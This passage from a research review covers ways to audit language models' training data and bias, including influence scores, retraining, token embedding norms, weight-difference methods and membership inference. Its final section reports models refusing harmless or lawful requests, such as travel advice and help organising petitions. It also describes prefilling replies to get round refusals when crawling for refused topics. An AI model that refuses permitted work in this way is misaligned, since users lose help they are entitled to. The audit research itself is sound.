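The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but developers of real models usually stop earlier. The usual fix is to add a constant to H, which changes what the formula measures. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which applies influence functions to grammar, therefore interprets the scores as the model's response to extra emphasis on a sentence, not as a prediction of what would happen if the model were retrained without it. H is also far too large to compute, with 49 quintillion entries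 for a model with 7 billion weights, so every practical method approximates it or leaves it out.

The most direct check is to compare the predictions with the results of retraining. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) describes such a check for GPT-2. The check uses 100 models, each trained on a different half of the training text, and tests whether the influence scores correctly rank the models by loss. Doing 100 training runs for a model like Olmo 3 Think 32B would cost an estimated $275 million.

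Researchers testing larger models usually check only whether the top-ranked examples are of the expected kind, which is easier. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, both now old, on ordinary instructions mixed with 20 harmful examples. They looked for the training example with the most influence on a harmful reply. Models tuned on the ordinary instructions alone kept refusing, so the harmful examples mattered as a group.

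When harmful examples made up half of the training data, three influence methods ranked a harmful example first in 82.5% to 95% of cases. When they made up 8%, the rate fell to between 10% and 21% for Mistral, and to between 0.1% and 7.3% for Llama, which is no better than picking at random. Comparing the model's activations for a training example and the text being traced succeeded at least 96% of the time. But harmful requests resemble one another, so this method would find them whether or not they had caused the model's behavior.

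In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test. They removed from a corpus every sentence they could find with a particular feature, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, and trained models on the full and filtered corpora. They kept only the questions that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. For each question, they checked how many of the ten most influential sentences had the feature.

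The best of the three methods tested reached 86% for sentences like "There are few cars". It reached only 35% for facts and 30% for reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", where BM25 keyword search scored 100%. These figures depend on comparing a correct sentence with an incorrect one, and this comparison was essential for two of the four grammatical features. Bias auditors can often build such pairs by changing "she" to "he".

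Many of the other sentences ranked as influential on reflexives had a related structure, such as "the boy hurt his knee". For facts learned from Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two things in the fact, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. Some of these sentences may have helped the model learn. Others ranked highly because the method gives a single name more weight in a very short sentence, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

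This test used small models trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens, and each was trained only once. For larger models, Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ruis and colleagues of models with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. In that study, documents that supported a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. Influence scores are therefore useful for choosing which documents to remove in a retraining experiment, but too unreliable to replace the experiment.

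### Retraining on different text

Retraining gives the strongest evidence because the experimenter chooses what changes. In an early example from 2023, Biderman and colleagues repeated the last 7% or 21% of a Pythia training run (about 21 billion or 63 billion tokens), replacing most masculine pronouns with feminine ones and changing nothing else. They could do this because they had the exact order of the training text.

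Biderman and colleagues found that the pronoun change lowered the bias score on a gender benchmark, but the experiment doesn't show why. The model may have weakened its links between jobs and genders, which would be a real reduction in stereotyping. Or it may have become more likely to use feminine pronouns everywhere, which could lower the score without reducing stereotyping.

In *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs*, Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues (2025) varied the whole corpus. They trained three model designs, based on GPT-2, Llama-3 and Mistral, on each of three corpora. One was HC4, their own collection of medical and scientific text. The others were SlimPajama and FineWeb, general collections that they cut to HC4's size of 89 billion tokens. The nine models had only 124 million to 179 million weights.

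The team took descriptions of patients in pain from medical exam questions and ended each with "He was prescribed" or "She was prescribed". They measured how probable each model found the names of nine opioids, first without the patient's ethnicity and then with it. A group's score is the number of opioids that became significantly more probable minus the number that became significantly less probable. These are the scores for American Indian or Alaska Native patients:

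| Corpus | GPT-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| HC4 | −3 | +9 | +6 |
| SlimPajama | −1 | +6 | −5 |
| FineWeb | −9 | +8 | −3 |

The corpus made a large difference for Mistral, but the model's design mattered at least as much. Every Llama-3 model scored well above zero and every GPT-2 model scored below zero, regardless of the corpus. The corpus had a clearer effect for elderly patients. The three HC4 models scored −2, −4 and −2, while the SlimPajama models scored +3, 0 and +5. An auditor who looked only at the data would have predicted only some of these biases. Maslenkova and colleagues do not know why the designs produced different scores.

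With only one model for each combination, some of the differences could be due to chance. Each corpus also had its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so the tokenizer could have caused some of the differences between corpora. The score counts drugs, so a tiny but consistent increase in probability counts as much as a large one. The models were also not competent at medicine, and one continued a case of chest pain with a prescription for a heart-lung transplant.

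Comparing whole corpora can't show which text matters because they differ in too many ways. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) changed one property at a time in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, which has the best-controlled experiments of the three. BabyLMs are small models that learn from about 100 million words, roughly what a 13-year-old has heard. Training the model used in the paper takes about 30 hours on a single graphics processor, compared with more than 500 for BERT, an influential 2018 model. The researchers measured bias by averaging two benchmarks that record how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to an anti-stereotyped one.

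In the first experiment, the researchers copied every sentence with a gendered word, reversed the gender in the copy and added it to the corpus. This balanced the genders but made the corpus 59% larger, so they trained a control model on a corpus with an equal number of randomly duplicated sentences. Both models did somewhat worse on language tests. The balanced corpus clearly reduced bias, while random duplication reduced it only slightly. Repeating the balanced run with four random seeds gave consistent results.

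Trhlik and colleagues tested toxic text in the same way. Classifiers marked 3.39% of the sentences as toxic or hateful, and removing them significantly reduced bias. Removing the same number of harmless sentences lowered language performance by the same amount but did not reduce bias as much. When a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, rewrote the toxic sentences instead, bias fell surprisingly little. They suggest that the rewriting may have introduced the larger model's own biases.

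This is good evidence that toxic text contributed to this model's bias. It does not settle whether developers should filter out such text, because toxicity filters also remove harmless writing about minorities.

### Do small models predict large ones?

Trhlik and colleagues checked whether their small model, a BabyLM, could stand in for BERT. They applied several existing bias-reduction methods to both models and compared the changes in bias and language performance. The correlation was 0.98, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. They used canonical correlation, which weights the two measures to maximize agreement between the models, and with only a few methods to compare, this can easily produce a strong match. They also applied the methods after pre-training, whereas the BabyLM is meant to predict the effect of changing the corpus before pre-training.

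A better sign is that the BabyLM closely reproduced a published result for RoBERTa, a larger relative of BERT, with about 1/800 of the computing. In both models, randomly changing the race and gender of people in the corpus reduced bias and slightly improved performance. But BERT and RoBERTa fill in missing words and are small by current standards. Trhlik and colleagues recommend using BabyLMs to find promising methods, then testing those methods on larger models, and say that models of this kind cannot replace ones that write text.

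Results may differ at larger scales. In Pythia, the link between term frequency and accuracy appeared only at 2.8 billion weights and above, at least 15 times the size of the clinical models. Sindlinger and colleagues found that the effect of removing text could grow or shrink as the training corpus grew. For words like "anymore", which usually need a negation, filtering out the relevant sentences lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points with 68 million training tokens and by 32 points with 5.6 billion. For "There are few cars", filtering had a large effect only with small corpora. Maslenkova and colleagues suspect that some of the biases they found would shrink in larger models, but they have not tested this.

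Models can also learn a pattern from related text when the direct examples are removed. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Misra and Mahowald removed all phrases like "a beautiful five days" from the training data, and models still learned to accept them. A larger corpus contains more related text, so deleting the openly sexist sentences might achieve less in a large model than in a BabyLM, but for now that is a guess. The small experiments show that particular kinds of text can cause bias, but not how much of a current model's bias comes from such text.

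### What post-training adds or removes

None of these retraining experiments included post-training, so their results describe base models, not the assistants people use. Post-training can reinforce what a model has already learned, for example when the fine-tuning data leans the same way as the pre-training corpora but more strongly, as it does for Olmo 3.

Further training can also reduce bias. When Trhlik and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and two BabyLMs on Wikipedia text with gendered words balanced or swapped, measured bias fell in all three. But they caution that corrections made after pre-training often hide bias from simple tests without removing it. For example, when a method subtracts gender from a model's activations, more flexible classifiers can often still recover the bias. A chatbot that avoids stereotypes on a standard benchmark may therefore still express them in a story or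 a job reference.

Post-training can bring out previously hidden effects of earlier training text, as preference optimisation did with refusal rates in *Similar Models Learn Differently*. None of the work described here has shown this for social bias.

Researchers could test this by training one model on the original corpus and another on an altered version, then giving both the same post-training. If the base models differed in bias and the difference persisted after post-training, pre-training would be the cause. Repeating the experiment with different post-training data would show whether that data could narrow or widen the difference. Fully open models such as Olmo 3 make this feasible because researchers can alter the last part of the published pre-training data and reuse the developers' post-training data.

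## Inferring undisclosed training data from the weights

Those experiments need a published corpus, and most developers of open-weight models do not provide one. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the two models' pre-training data in three sentences. The data was trillions of tokens of text, focused on science, coding and general knowledge. OpenAI filtered it to remove harmful content, especially about hazardous biology, and the models' knowledge ends in June 2024.

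An auditor who wants to know more has to infer it from the weights. Researchers have looked for traces of the corpus in how a model stores its vocabulary. They have also searched for public text that would have changed the weights in the same way as the training data did, estimated how much of that data came from each source, and tested whether it included particular documents.

### Why rarely trained tokens stand out

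Developers usually build a model's tokenizer before they train the model, often from a smaller collection of text. The common method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges tokens that often appear side by side. A string that is frequent in the tokenizer's text therefore gets its own token, even if it rarely appears in the model's training data.

A single document can be enough to add tokens to a model's vocabulary. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) traced several odd tokens in the code model StarCoder2 to the published text used to train its tokenizer. The tokens for Swiss German dialects came from one file of solutions to a word game.

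A token's embedding is the list of numbers a model looks up for that token, and it forms one row of the model's input matrix. Most models also have a separate output matrix, with one row per token, which they use to compute the probability that each token comes next. Tokens that rarely appeared in the training data end up with unusual rows in both matrices.

In the input matrix, training adjusts a row only when its token appears in the text. But many developers also apply weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The norm (length) of an unused row therefore moves toward zero. If each step shrinks the row by 0.003%, its norm falls to about 5% of its original value after 100,000 steps.

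In the output matrix, every row changes at every step. Under the standard training loss, the gradient for the row of token v is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_v} = (p_v - \mathbf{1}[v = y])\, h$$

where h is the model's final activation, p_v is the probability it gave to token v, and y is the token that actually came next. The term in bold is 1 if v was the right answer and 0 otherwise. For a token that never occurs it is always 0, so each step pushes the row away from h. All unused tokens receive similar pushes, and their rows end up pointing in nearly the same direction.

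Land and Bartolo turned this into a test that needs only the weights and the tokenizer. If a model has separate input and output embedding matrices, they rank its tokens by the norm of their input rows. If it uses one matrix for both, they average the rows of tokens known to be unused and measure how closely each remaining token's row points in that direction. They then prompt the model to repeat each of the 2% of tokens that look most likely to be under-trained, and confirm a token as under-trained if the model never gives it a probability of 1% or more.

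Land and Bartolo could check the method on OLMo v1.7, an earlier model from the Allen Institute for AI, because its developers supplied counts of how often each token appeared in training. The scores tracked those counts closely for both common and rare tokens. When Land and Bartolo prompted the model with all 49,575 eligible tokens, they confirmed 191 as under-trained, and 175 of these were already on their shortlist of 993.

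The number of under-trained tokens depends heavily on how closely the tokenizer's training text matches the model's. Pythia and its tokenizer were both trained on The Pile, and only 14 of the 993 tokens suspected of being under-trained were confirmed. A long list of under-trained tokens is therefore evidence that the two sets of training text differed, and the model's training text probably lacked each token on the list.

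The test has limitations. The first version of OLMo was trained without weight decay, so the norms of its input rows were uninformative. A token can also fail the repetition test for other reasons, for example because the model translates it into English instead. The method finds gaps in a corpus, whereas an auditor looking for bias usually wants to know what the corpus contained.

### Reading the vocabulary of gpt-oss

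OpenAI has used much the same tokenizer since GPT-4o, so the gpt-oss weights also offer clues about the company's closed models. An independent analysis from September 2025 measured the norm of every row in the gpt-oss embedding matrix. About 936 tokens, just under 0.5% of the vocabulary, had norms near 2, while the largest norms were above 200.

These 936 low-norm tokens reveal little about the corpus, because almost all are entries that OpenAI reserved for future use or single bytes that seldom or never stand alone in text. Among tokens with non-English characters, those with the highest norms surprisingly included phrases from Chinese gambling and pornography sites, as well as words in Abkhaz, a language of the Caucasus.

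If weight decay shrinks unused rows, high norms suggest that the model trained on these phrases. But a norm also depends on the row's starting values, the strength of the decay, how large the updates were and how late in training they came. Among English tokens, words such as "accordingly" and "code" have the highest norms. This could mean that reinforcement learning on code came last, or that words used in reasoning receive especially large updates.

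gpt-oss uses separate matrices for input and output, which answers another objection, that the argument would fail if it used one matrix for both. OpenAI's model card lists 1.16 billion weights for the two combined, which matches two matrices of 201,088 tokens by 2,880 numbers each. It is still an assumption that OpenAI applied ordinary weight decay to them.

Questioning the models gave better evidence. A model receives a token as a single unit rather than as separate characters, so it can translate the token only if it has learned the meaning from text that contained it. The analysis took about 50 Chinese tokens with the highest norms and asked several OpenAI models, four times each, to translate them and name the language. GPT-5 answered correctly every time for 18 of the 49 tokens in the published table and failed every time for 19. Anthropic's Claude 4 always answered correctly, so the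 phrases are not hard to translate.

This is good evidence that some of the phrases were in GPT-5's training data, but not that OpenAI trained it on pornography sites. The phrases also appear on GitHub, the code-sharing site, both in spam and in moderators' blocklists. Tokens with more GitHub search results were recognised more often (a rank correlation of 0.45), but this may be because those phrases are more common everywhere. The source matters for an audit of bias because the surrounding text would teach a model very different associations for the same phrase in a blocklist and on a pornographic page.

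### Decomposing the output matrix

Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, tried to read the contents of a corpus from the output matrix alone. The method is singular value decomposition, which rewrites the matrix W as

$$W = U S V^{\top}$$

Each column of V is a direction in the model's activation space. The matching number in S, the singular value, measures how strongly the output matrix responds along that direction. The matching column of U gives each token a score for how much the direction raises or lowers that token's logit. Miyashita listed the 20 highest-scoring tokens for each of the 30 strongest directions and looked for common themes.

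Suppose a weight matrix has one row for each of four tokens. The rows for "the" and "and" are both (3, 0), and the rows for "colour" and "flavour" are both (0, 1). The strongest direction is the first axis, with a singular value of √18 (about 4.2), and its top tokens are "the" and "and". The second axis has a singular value of √2 (about 1.4), and its top tokens are "colour" and "flavour". An auditor might conclude from these British spellings that the corpus contained British text.

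In gpt-oss-120b, Miyashita found groups of punctuation marks, software terms, capitalised words from technical specifications, and Chinese characters. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B, the most coherent groups consisted of Korean characters, and several others contained words Miyashita considered too offensive to print. The offensive groups were present before and after post-training. In Google's Gemma-2-2B, the strongest direction corresponded to English words printed with the long s, a letter that went out of use around 1800. Miyashita concluded that Google's corpus must contain many old books.

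But under-trained tokens could produce the same pattern. If we add 40 unused tokens to the toy vocabulary, all with the row (0, −1), the second axis has a singular value of √42, or about 6.5. It becomes the strongest direction, although none of those tokens appeared in the training data. The unused rows also look like an unusually coherent group because they point the same way.

This may be what happened with Gemma. Land and Bartolo had tested first-generation Gemma models, whose vocabulary is the same size, and found many tokens with the long s among the under-trained ones. Their example was German and Miyashita's are mostly English, so the two lists may not overlap. Still, the old spellings could mean that Google's tokenizer was trained on old books but the model saw very few of them, the opposite of what Miyashita concluded.

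A list of the highest-scoring tokens shows only one end of each direction. The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, so in the toy example the software could list either the unused tokens or "colour" and "flavour" as the top tokens of the second axis.

Miyashita also proposes finding neglected tokens with a score that adds up each token's contributions across all directions. With a rule-of-thumb cutoff, it flags 9,819 tokens in gpt-oss-120b, more than ten times the number with very low norms in the input matrix. Many of the lowest-scoring tokens are Chinese lottery phrases, similar to those with some of the highest norms in the input matrix. An auditor who looked at only one of the matrices could misjudge how often the model had seen these phrases.

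The comparison before and after post-training is more convincing because it does not depend on what the groups mean. Gemma's output matrix hardly changed, and Qwen's offensive groups remained even though other parts of its matrix changed considerably. However, a word's presence in the output matrix does not show that the model tends to use it. Miyashita also did not test the method on a model with a public corpus. Pythia or Olmo 3 would allow this test, as OLMo did for under-trained tokens.

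### Matching public documents to a change in the weights

When developers publish a model both before and after fine-tuning, an auditor can subtract one set of weights from the other to see what fine-tuning changed. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin et al., 2025) used this difference to look for public documents that would have changed the model in a similar way.

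The method takes the two sets of weights and a large pool of public text. For a classification task, the fine-tuned model first labels each document in the pool. The program then computes the gradient of the original model's loss on each document. Since training moves weights against the gradient, a document x scores highly if

$$-\nabla_\theta \ell(x; \theta_0) \cdot (\theta_f - \theta_0)$$

is large, where θ₀ stands for the original weights and θ_f for the fine-tuned ones. In words, training on the document would have moved the model towards the version that the developer released.

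Choosing the documents with the highest individual scores works badly because they tend to resemble one another. Suppose fine-tuning changed a model's two weights by (1, 1). Documents A and B would each push the weights by (3, 2), and document C would push them by (1, 2). A and B are each closer to the direction of the fine-tuning change than C is. But A and C together push by (4, 4), which matches that direction exactly, while A and B together push by (6, 4), which is no closer than either alone. The method therefore selects documents one at a time based on their combined push. It uses only the last layer's gradient to save computation, and it repeats the comparison at several points on a straight line between the original and fine-tuned weights.

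To test the selection, Morris and colleagues chose 1,000 documents from a pool of 10,000 and trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. They compared this model with one trained on a random selection and one trained on the real data, which had 10,000 examples. The classification tests used GPT-2 medium and a pool of Wikipedia passages. AG News sorts news articles into four topics, DBPedia sorts short factual texts into 14 classes, and IMDB sorts film reviews into positive and negative. The last two rows give perplexity on web pages from the MSMARCO collection. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.

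| Test | Random documents | Selected documents | Real training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, accuracy | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| DBPedia, accuracy | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| IMDB, accuracy | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |
| MSMARCO, perplexity, Llama 3.2 3B | 3.31 | 2.30 | 2.01 |
| MSMARCO, perplexity, Llama 3.2 1B | 4.15 | 2.61 | 2.15 |

The AG News result is the best of the three classification results. On IMDB, where guessing gets half the answers right, the selected documents closed only a third of the gap between random and real data. Much of the performance also comes from the fine-tuned model's labels, which pass on much of what it learned. With these labels, even random Wikipedia passages reach 65.6% on AG News.

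A simpler method, picking the documents that were easiest for the model to predict, did almost as well with the 1B model (a perplexity of 2.63 against 2.61) but clearly worse with the 3B model (2.76 against 2.30).

The main problem for an auditor is that the selected documents function like the training data but don't resemble it much. Morris and colleagues measured how far the selected documents were from the training data, using numerical summaries of their meaning. On AG News, the distance was 1.07 for selected documents and 1.11 for random ones. When the researchers used real training examples instead, it fell to 0.685. On the web pages, the selected documents were no closer to the training data than random documents were.

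The results also depend on the pool. For AG News, accuracy ranged from 36% with a pool of film reviews to 82% with a pool of other AG News articles. If an auditor's pool contains no text like the developer's, the method still returns 1,000 documents, and the auditor can't tell from the output that all of them are poor matches. The method does better when the pool happens to contain the real training data, and may then help the auditor find it.

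These results concern only fine-tuning data. The method requires the weights from before the training being audited, so it cannot reconstruct a pre-training corpus from a finished base model. The tests were also small, with every text cut to 64 tokens.

### Estimating the mix of sources

An auditor may care less about individual documents than about proportions, such as how much of the data came from news sites. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimates these proportions from the original and fine-tuned weights. The auditor also has to name the possible sources, which the paper calls domains, and supply sample texts from each.

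Developers rarely release the real intermediate checkpoints, so WARP first creates its own by blending the two sets of weights. For each of 15 blended models, it computes how far each sample text would push the weights towards the fine-tuned model. It rescales these scores and averages them by domain, which gives a table with one row per domain and one column per blended model. Domains that made up more of the fine-tuning data should have higher scores.

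A simple formula can convert the table into shares that add up to 100%. A small neural network does this more accurately, but to train it, the auditor has to fine-tune the original model many times on mixtures with known shares and compute a table for each. The network then learns which tables go with which mixtures.

Huang and colleagues tested WARP on BERT and GPT-2-Small, two early and very small models. They used four text collections and treated the classes in each as domains, so "sports" and "business" counted as separate sources. For each collection, they fine-tuned each model on 40 mixtures of 5,000 examples. They measured error as the average difference between a domain's true and estimated share, in percentage points.

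| Method | BERT | GPT-2-Small |
|---|---|---|
| Assume equal shares | 15.4 | 15.4 |
| Count sample texts that became easier to predict | 6.3 | 14.1 |
| WARP, simple formula | 8.6 | 12.7 |
| WARP, neural network | 4.6 | 10.4 |

The average error for GPT-2-Small on AG News was 11.5 points, which is large enough to change an audit's conclusion. If the true shares were 50%, 30%, 10% and 10%, an estimate of 38%, 19%, 22% and 21% would have that average error and would make the second-largest domain look like the smallest.

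Huang and colleagues write that even the simple formula beats all the baselines, but on BERT it did worse than one of them, which counts the texts that became easier to predict. This baseline also beat the best version of WARP on two of the four collections for each model. But the researchers chose the baseline's cutoff to maximise accuracy, which an auditor without the training data could not do. With ten domains, WARP's estimates for GPT-2-Small were barely better than assuming equal shares.

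WARP did not need the real checkpoints, which is encouraging for practical use. Replacing the blended models with real checkpoints made its estimates worse. WARP also beat the baselines on AG News, whether GPT-2-Small's training stopped early or continued well past the point where the model stopped improving.

The conditions were still much easier than those of a real audit. The auditor knew every possible domain, had samples from the same collection as the training data, and tested the neural network on models that had been fine-tuned in the same way as those it learned from. Current models go through several training stages with different objectives and dozens of data sources. Huang and colleagues do not settle whether a straight line between two sets of weights is a useful approximation of the path the weights take through such training.

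### Testing whether a model trained on a particular text

Membership inference uses a model's behaviour to estimate whether a given text was in its training data. Methods usually start with the model's loss on the text, since a model tends to predict text better if it has trained on it. But the loss can also be low because the text is simple or repetitive. Some methods therefore subtract the loss of a second model on the same text, and others use only the least predictable tokens.

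To evaluate a method, researchers need texts they know were in the training data (members) and texts that were not (non-members). They usually report the AUROC, the probability that the method gives a randomly chosen member a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect method gives 100%.

Suitable non-members are hard to find. Researchers often use text written after the model's training data ends, because the model cannot have seen it. But newer text also differs in its topics, names and events. Suppose the members date from 2022 and the non-members from 2025, and half of the non-members mention something that happened after 2022. A program that flags those mentions and guesses on the rest has an AUROC of 75% without using the model. Differences in topic or style cause the same problem.

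According to *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (Yin, Morris and colleagues, 2026), another limit of existing methods is that they all query the model without changing it. Yin and colleagues instead train a copy of the model further and see which texts it learns to reproduce.

The researchers give a copy of the model the beginning of a candidate text and let it write several continuations. Reinforcement learning rewards a continuation for sharing words or phrases with the real ending, or with one of several endings taken from other candidates. After many rounds, the researchers generate new continuations and measure how closely these match the real ending. They treat a close match as evidence that the text was in the original model's training data.

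The researchers include the other endings to limit what the copy can learn from the rewards. If they rewarded only the real ending, the copy could learn the text during the test, whether or not the original model had trained on it. Ordinary fine-tuning on the candidate texts has this problem. In a comparison on competition mathematics problems, detection got worse as fine-tuning continued but improved with reinforcement learning.

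Yin and colleagues report an average improvement of 10.7% over the previous runner-up. On the nine tests with original (not paraphrased) text, their best version scored on average about four percentage points higher than the best older method for each test. It lost narrowly on two of them to the method that uses a second model for comparison. Five of the tests show how much the choice of non-members matters.

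| Members | Non-members | Active reconstruction | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific preprints | Later preprints | 92.4% | 81.5% |
| Mathematics problems, 2021–2024 | Problems from 2025 | 85.9% | 78.3% |
| Books | Books from after 2023 | 78.4% | 73.6% |
| Olympiad problems | Random selection from the same set | 70.5% | 70.3% |
| Wikipedia articles | Versions matched to reduce date differences | 60.6% | 54.3% |

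The three highest scores come from the tests that separate the groups by date. These scores may partly reflect recognition of newer text, although the tests also use different models and kinds of text. On the preprints, one older method scored 37.4%, well below chance. It tended to rate the later papers as more familiar than the ones in the training data, so the two groups probably differed in some other way too.

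The method's best result, an AUROC of 98.4%, has a similar weakness. In that test, a Qwen model had trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek R1, and the non-members appear to be Google Gemini's reasoning on the same questions. A detector could succeed by recognising DeepSeek's style. That could help an auditor find out which model generated another model's training data, but it would not show which particular texts that data included.

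A high AUROC does not make individual results reliable, because false hits can outnumber true ones when few of the candidate texts were in the training data.

### What this evidence can support about bias

None of these methods can measure the political balance of a hidden corpus. In Dolma 3, the left-leaning share exceeded the right-leaning share by only 1.7 percentage points. WARP's average error was 4.6 points even in its best case, on a tiny model with known domains. Another limitation is that WARP works on fine-tuning data, and a model with a secret corpus may have no public version from before the relevant training.

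Claims that a corpus contained something are easier to support. If GPT-5 can translate a token that only makes sense as an advertisement for a gambling site, it probably trained on text containing that phrase. This evidence could contradict a developer's claim to have removed all such text. It doesn't show how common the text was or whether it affected the model's behaviour.

Membership inference could in principle show that a developer used articles from a particular news outlet. The auditor would need unused articles from the same outlet and period for comparison, but can rarely identify them when the corpus is secret. Proving that a corpus lacked something is even harder. An under-trained token suggests that one string was missing, but the same idea may appear thousands of times in other words.

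Data matching is more useful for planning retraining experiments. If the selected documents contain many stereotypes, an auditor can train the public base model on them with and without the stereotypes. A difference in bias would show that such text can produce the bias in that model, but not that the developer used such text.

Unless developers publish their data, or disclosure laws require them to, the best way to judge these methods is to test them on fully open models. An auditor could estimate the contents of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data from its weights alone, then check the estimate against the published files. WARP's developers chose the mixtures they tested it on, and Yin and colleagues tested Olmo 3 on preprints separated by date. A blind test on a full set of post-training data would give a much better idea than either of those tests of how far to trust claims about undisclosed data.

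## Mapping the topics a model has been trained to refuse

Developers who keep their pre-training corpus secret usually keep their post-training data secret too. But models learn to refuse mainly from example refusals, so if a model declines to discuss a topic, its post-training data probably contained refusals on that topic or a related one. A list of the topics a model refuses is therefore evidence about its unpublished post-training data.

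Auditors usually measure refusals with a fixed set of questions, which can only reveal refusals that somebody thought to test for. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) describe a refusal that few people would have anticipated. DeepSeek refused to give them travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

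### Having the model propose the topics

Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, had the model itself generate candidate topics. Their program resembles a web crawler, which finds new pages by following links from pages it already has. It starts from a generic phrase and has the model list sensitive topics. Because the model may decline, the program supplies the beginning of the reply and the model continues it.

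The program discards entries that repeat earlier ones and tests the rest. For each entry, the model writes six requests on the subject, and the program submits them in the ordinary way. If the model refuses at least half, the program adds the entry to the list and can use it as a starting point for another round. At the end, a language model groups similar entries into topics.

The test is necessary because a model's description of its own rules may be wrong. It removes topics the model lists but answers. It can't recover topics the model never lists, and borderline topics may pass or fail by chance. If refusals are independent, a topic the model refuses 20% of the time has about a 10% chance of passing the test, and one it refuses 40% of the time has a 46% chance. Two crawls of the same model could therefore produce somewhat different lists.

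### Checking the crawler against published safety data

Rager and colleagues tested their crawler on Tulu-3-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that the Allen Institute for AI fine-tuned on public data. The safety part of that data covers 36 topics. According to the paper's abstract, the crawler found 31 of them within 1,000 prompts, but the results by category add up to 30, which matches the recall of 0.83 in the main text.

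Asking the model directly what it refuses is much simpler and worked almost as well, revealing 28 topics with fewer prompts. Both methods found all 16 topics that involve harm, such as misinformation and privacy. The crawler's two extra topics were subjective questions and requests for kinds of output that the model can't produce. Both methods missed several kinds of request that treat the model as a person, such as a user sharing a dream.

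The wording of the test requests also affected which refusals the crawler found. An early version asked the model for its opinion of each entry. This detected refusals on subjects such as fraud but missed those that depend on the form of a request, for example when a user leaves out necessary information. The crawler detected these too once the model was made to write full requests.

Tulu was a fairly easy test, since an auditor could guess most of its harmful topics without a crawler. Recall also doesn't account for any false entries on the crawler's list.

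### Llama 3.3 and two models derived from it

The crawler was more useful on models with undisclosed post-training data. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-70B by distillation, fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on the outputs of its own larger model, R1. Perplexity, an American search company, then fine-tuned a version called R1-1776 to remove political censorship.

In Rager and colleagues' comparison, all three models refused requests about crimes such as fraud. DeepSeek-R1-70B also refused every category of topic sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, including Taiwan, protests and the Covid-19 pandemic, while Llama-3.3-70B refused none of them. Asking DeepSeek-R1-70B directly what it refuses did not reveal these topics.

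Because DeepSeek started from Llama, the political refusals must have come from the later fine-tuning, though DeepSeek may not have added them deliberately. *R1dacted* (2025) reports tests of six distilled DeepSeek models on 10,030 politically sensitive prompts and suggests that some of R1's censored replies may have ended up in the distillation data.

DeepSeek-R1-70B normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but it left the reasoning empty in 96% of refusals. Rager and colleagues see this as a sign of memorised replies. However, empty reasoning is a poor way to detect refusals, because only 60% of the responses with empty reasoning were refusals. The sample was balanced between refusals and answers, so about 64% of the answers must have had empty reasoning too. Some of these answers were brief and harmless, and others were longer and followed official Chinese positions. When the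 researchers forced the reasoning to be empty on 100 harmless questions, the model refused only three.

Developers often quantise a model, storing each weight less precisely to make the model cheaper to run. The 8-bit version of R1-1776 refused 10 clusters of political topics, while the 16-bit version refused none. A Perplexity engineer confirmed to Rager and colleagues that the company had evaluated the 16-bit version but was serving the 8-bit one to customers. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

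Rounding may have undone part of Perplexity's fine-tuning. Suppose a weight is 0.500 in DeepSeek's model and fine-tuning moves it to 0.503. If the 8-bit format can store only multiples of 0.01, both values become 0.50 and the change disappears. The comparison doesn't test this explanation, but it does show that an audit of one version may not apply to a compressed copy. This matters because many people run open-weight models in compressed form.

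### Comparing countries and languages

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in most cases 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the five American models refused more than 2.8% of the time. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so general caution or lower capability cannot fully explain the Chinese models' refusals. Most of the models date from 2023, but DeepSeek and GPT-4o are from 2025.

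In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and controlled the requests more tightly. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition. Matching requests differed only in the city names and the word for the government. The table shows how often each group of models refused in English.

| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Fictional place |
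|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

The Chinese models refused 62 percentage points more often when an otherwise identical request concerned China, which general caution can't explain. But the American models also refused requests about China more often, so such a gap alone doesn't show that Chinese regulation is the cause.

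The Chinese models refused 59.7% of requests that involved organising people and 32.6% of those that only expressed an opinion. The difference was just as large when the activity supported the government. Earlier research found that censorship of Chinese social media also targeted collective action more than criticism. Liu and colleagues do not claim that regulation caused the refusals, because Chinese and American models also differ in their training data and design. Their experiments also can't show whether a refusal came from the model's weights or a company's filters.

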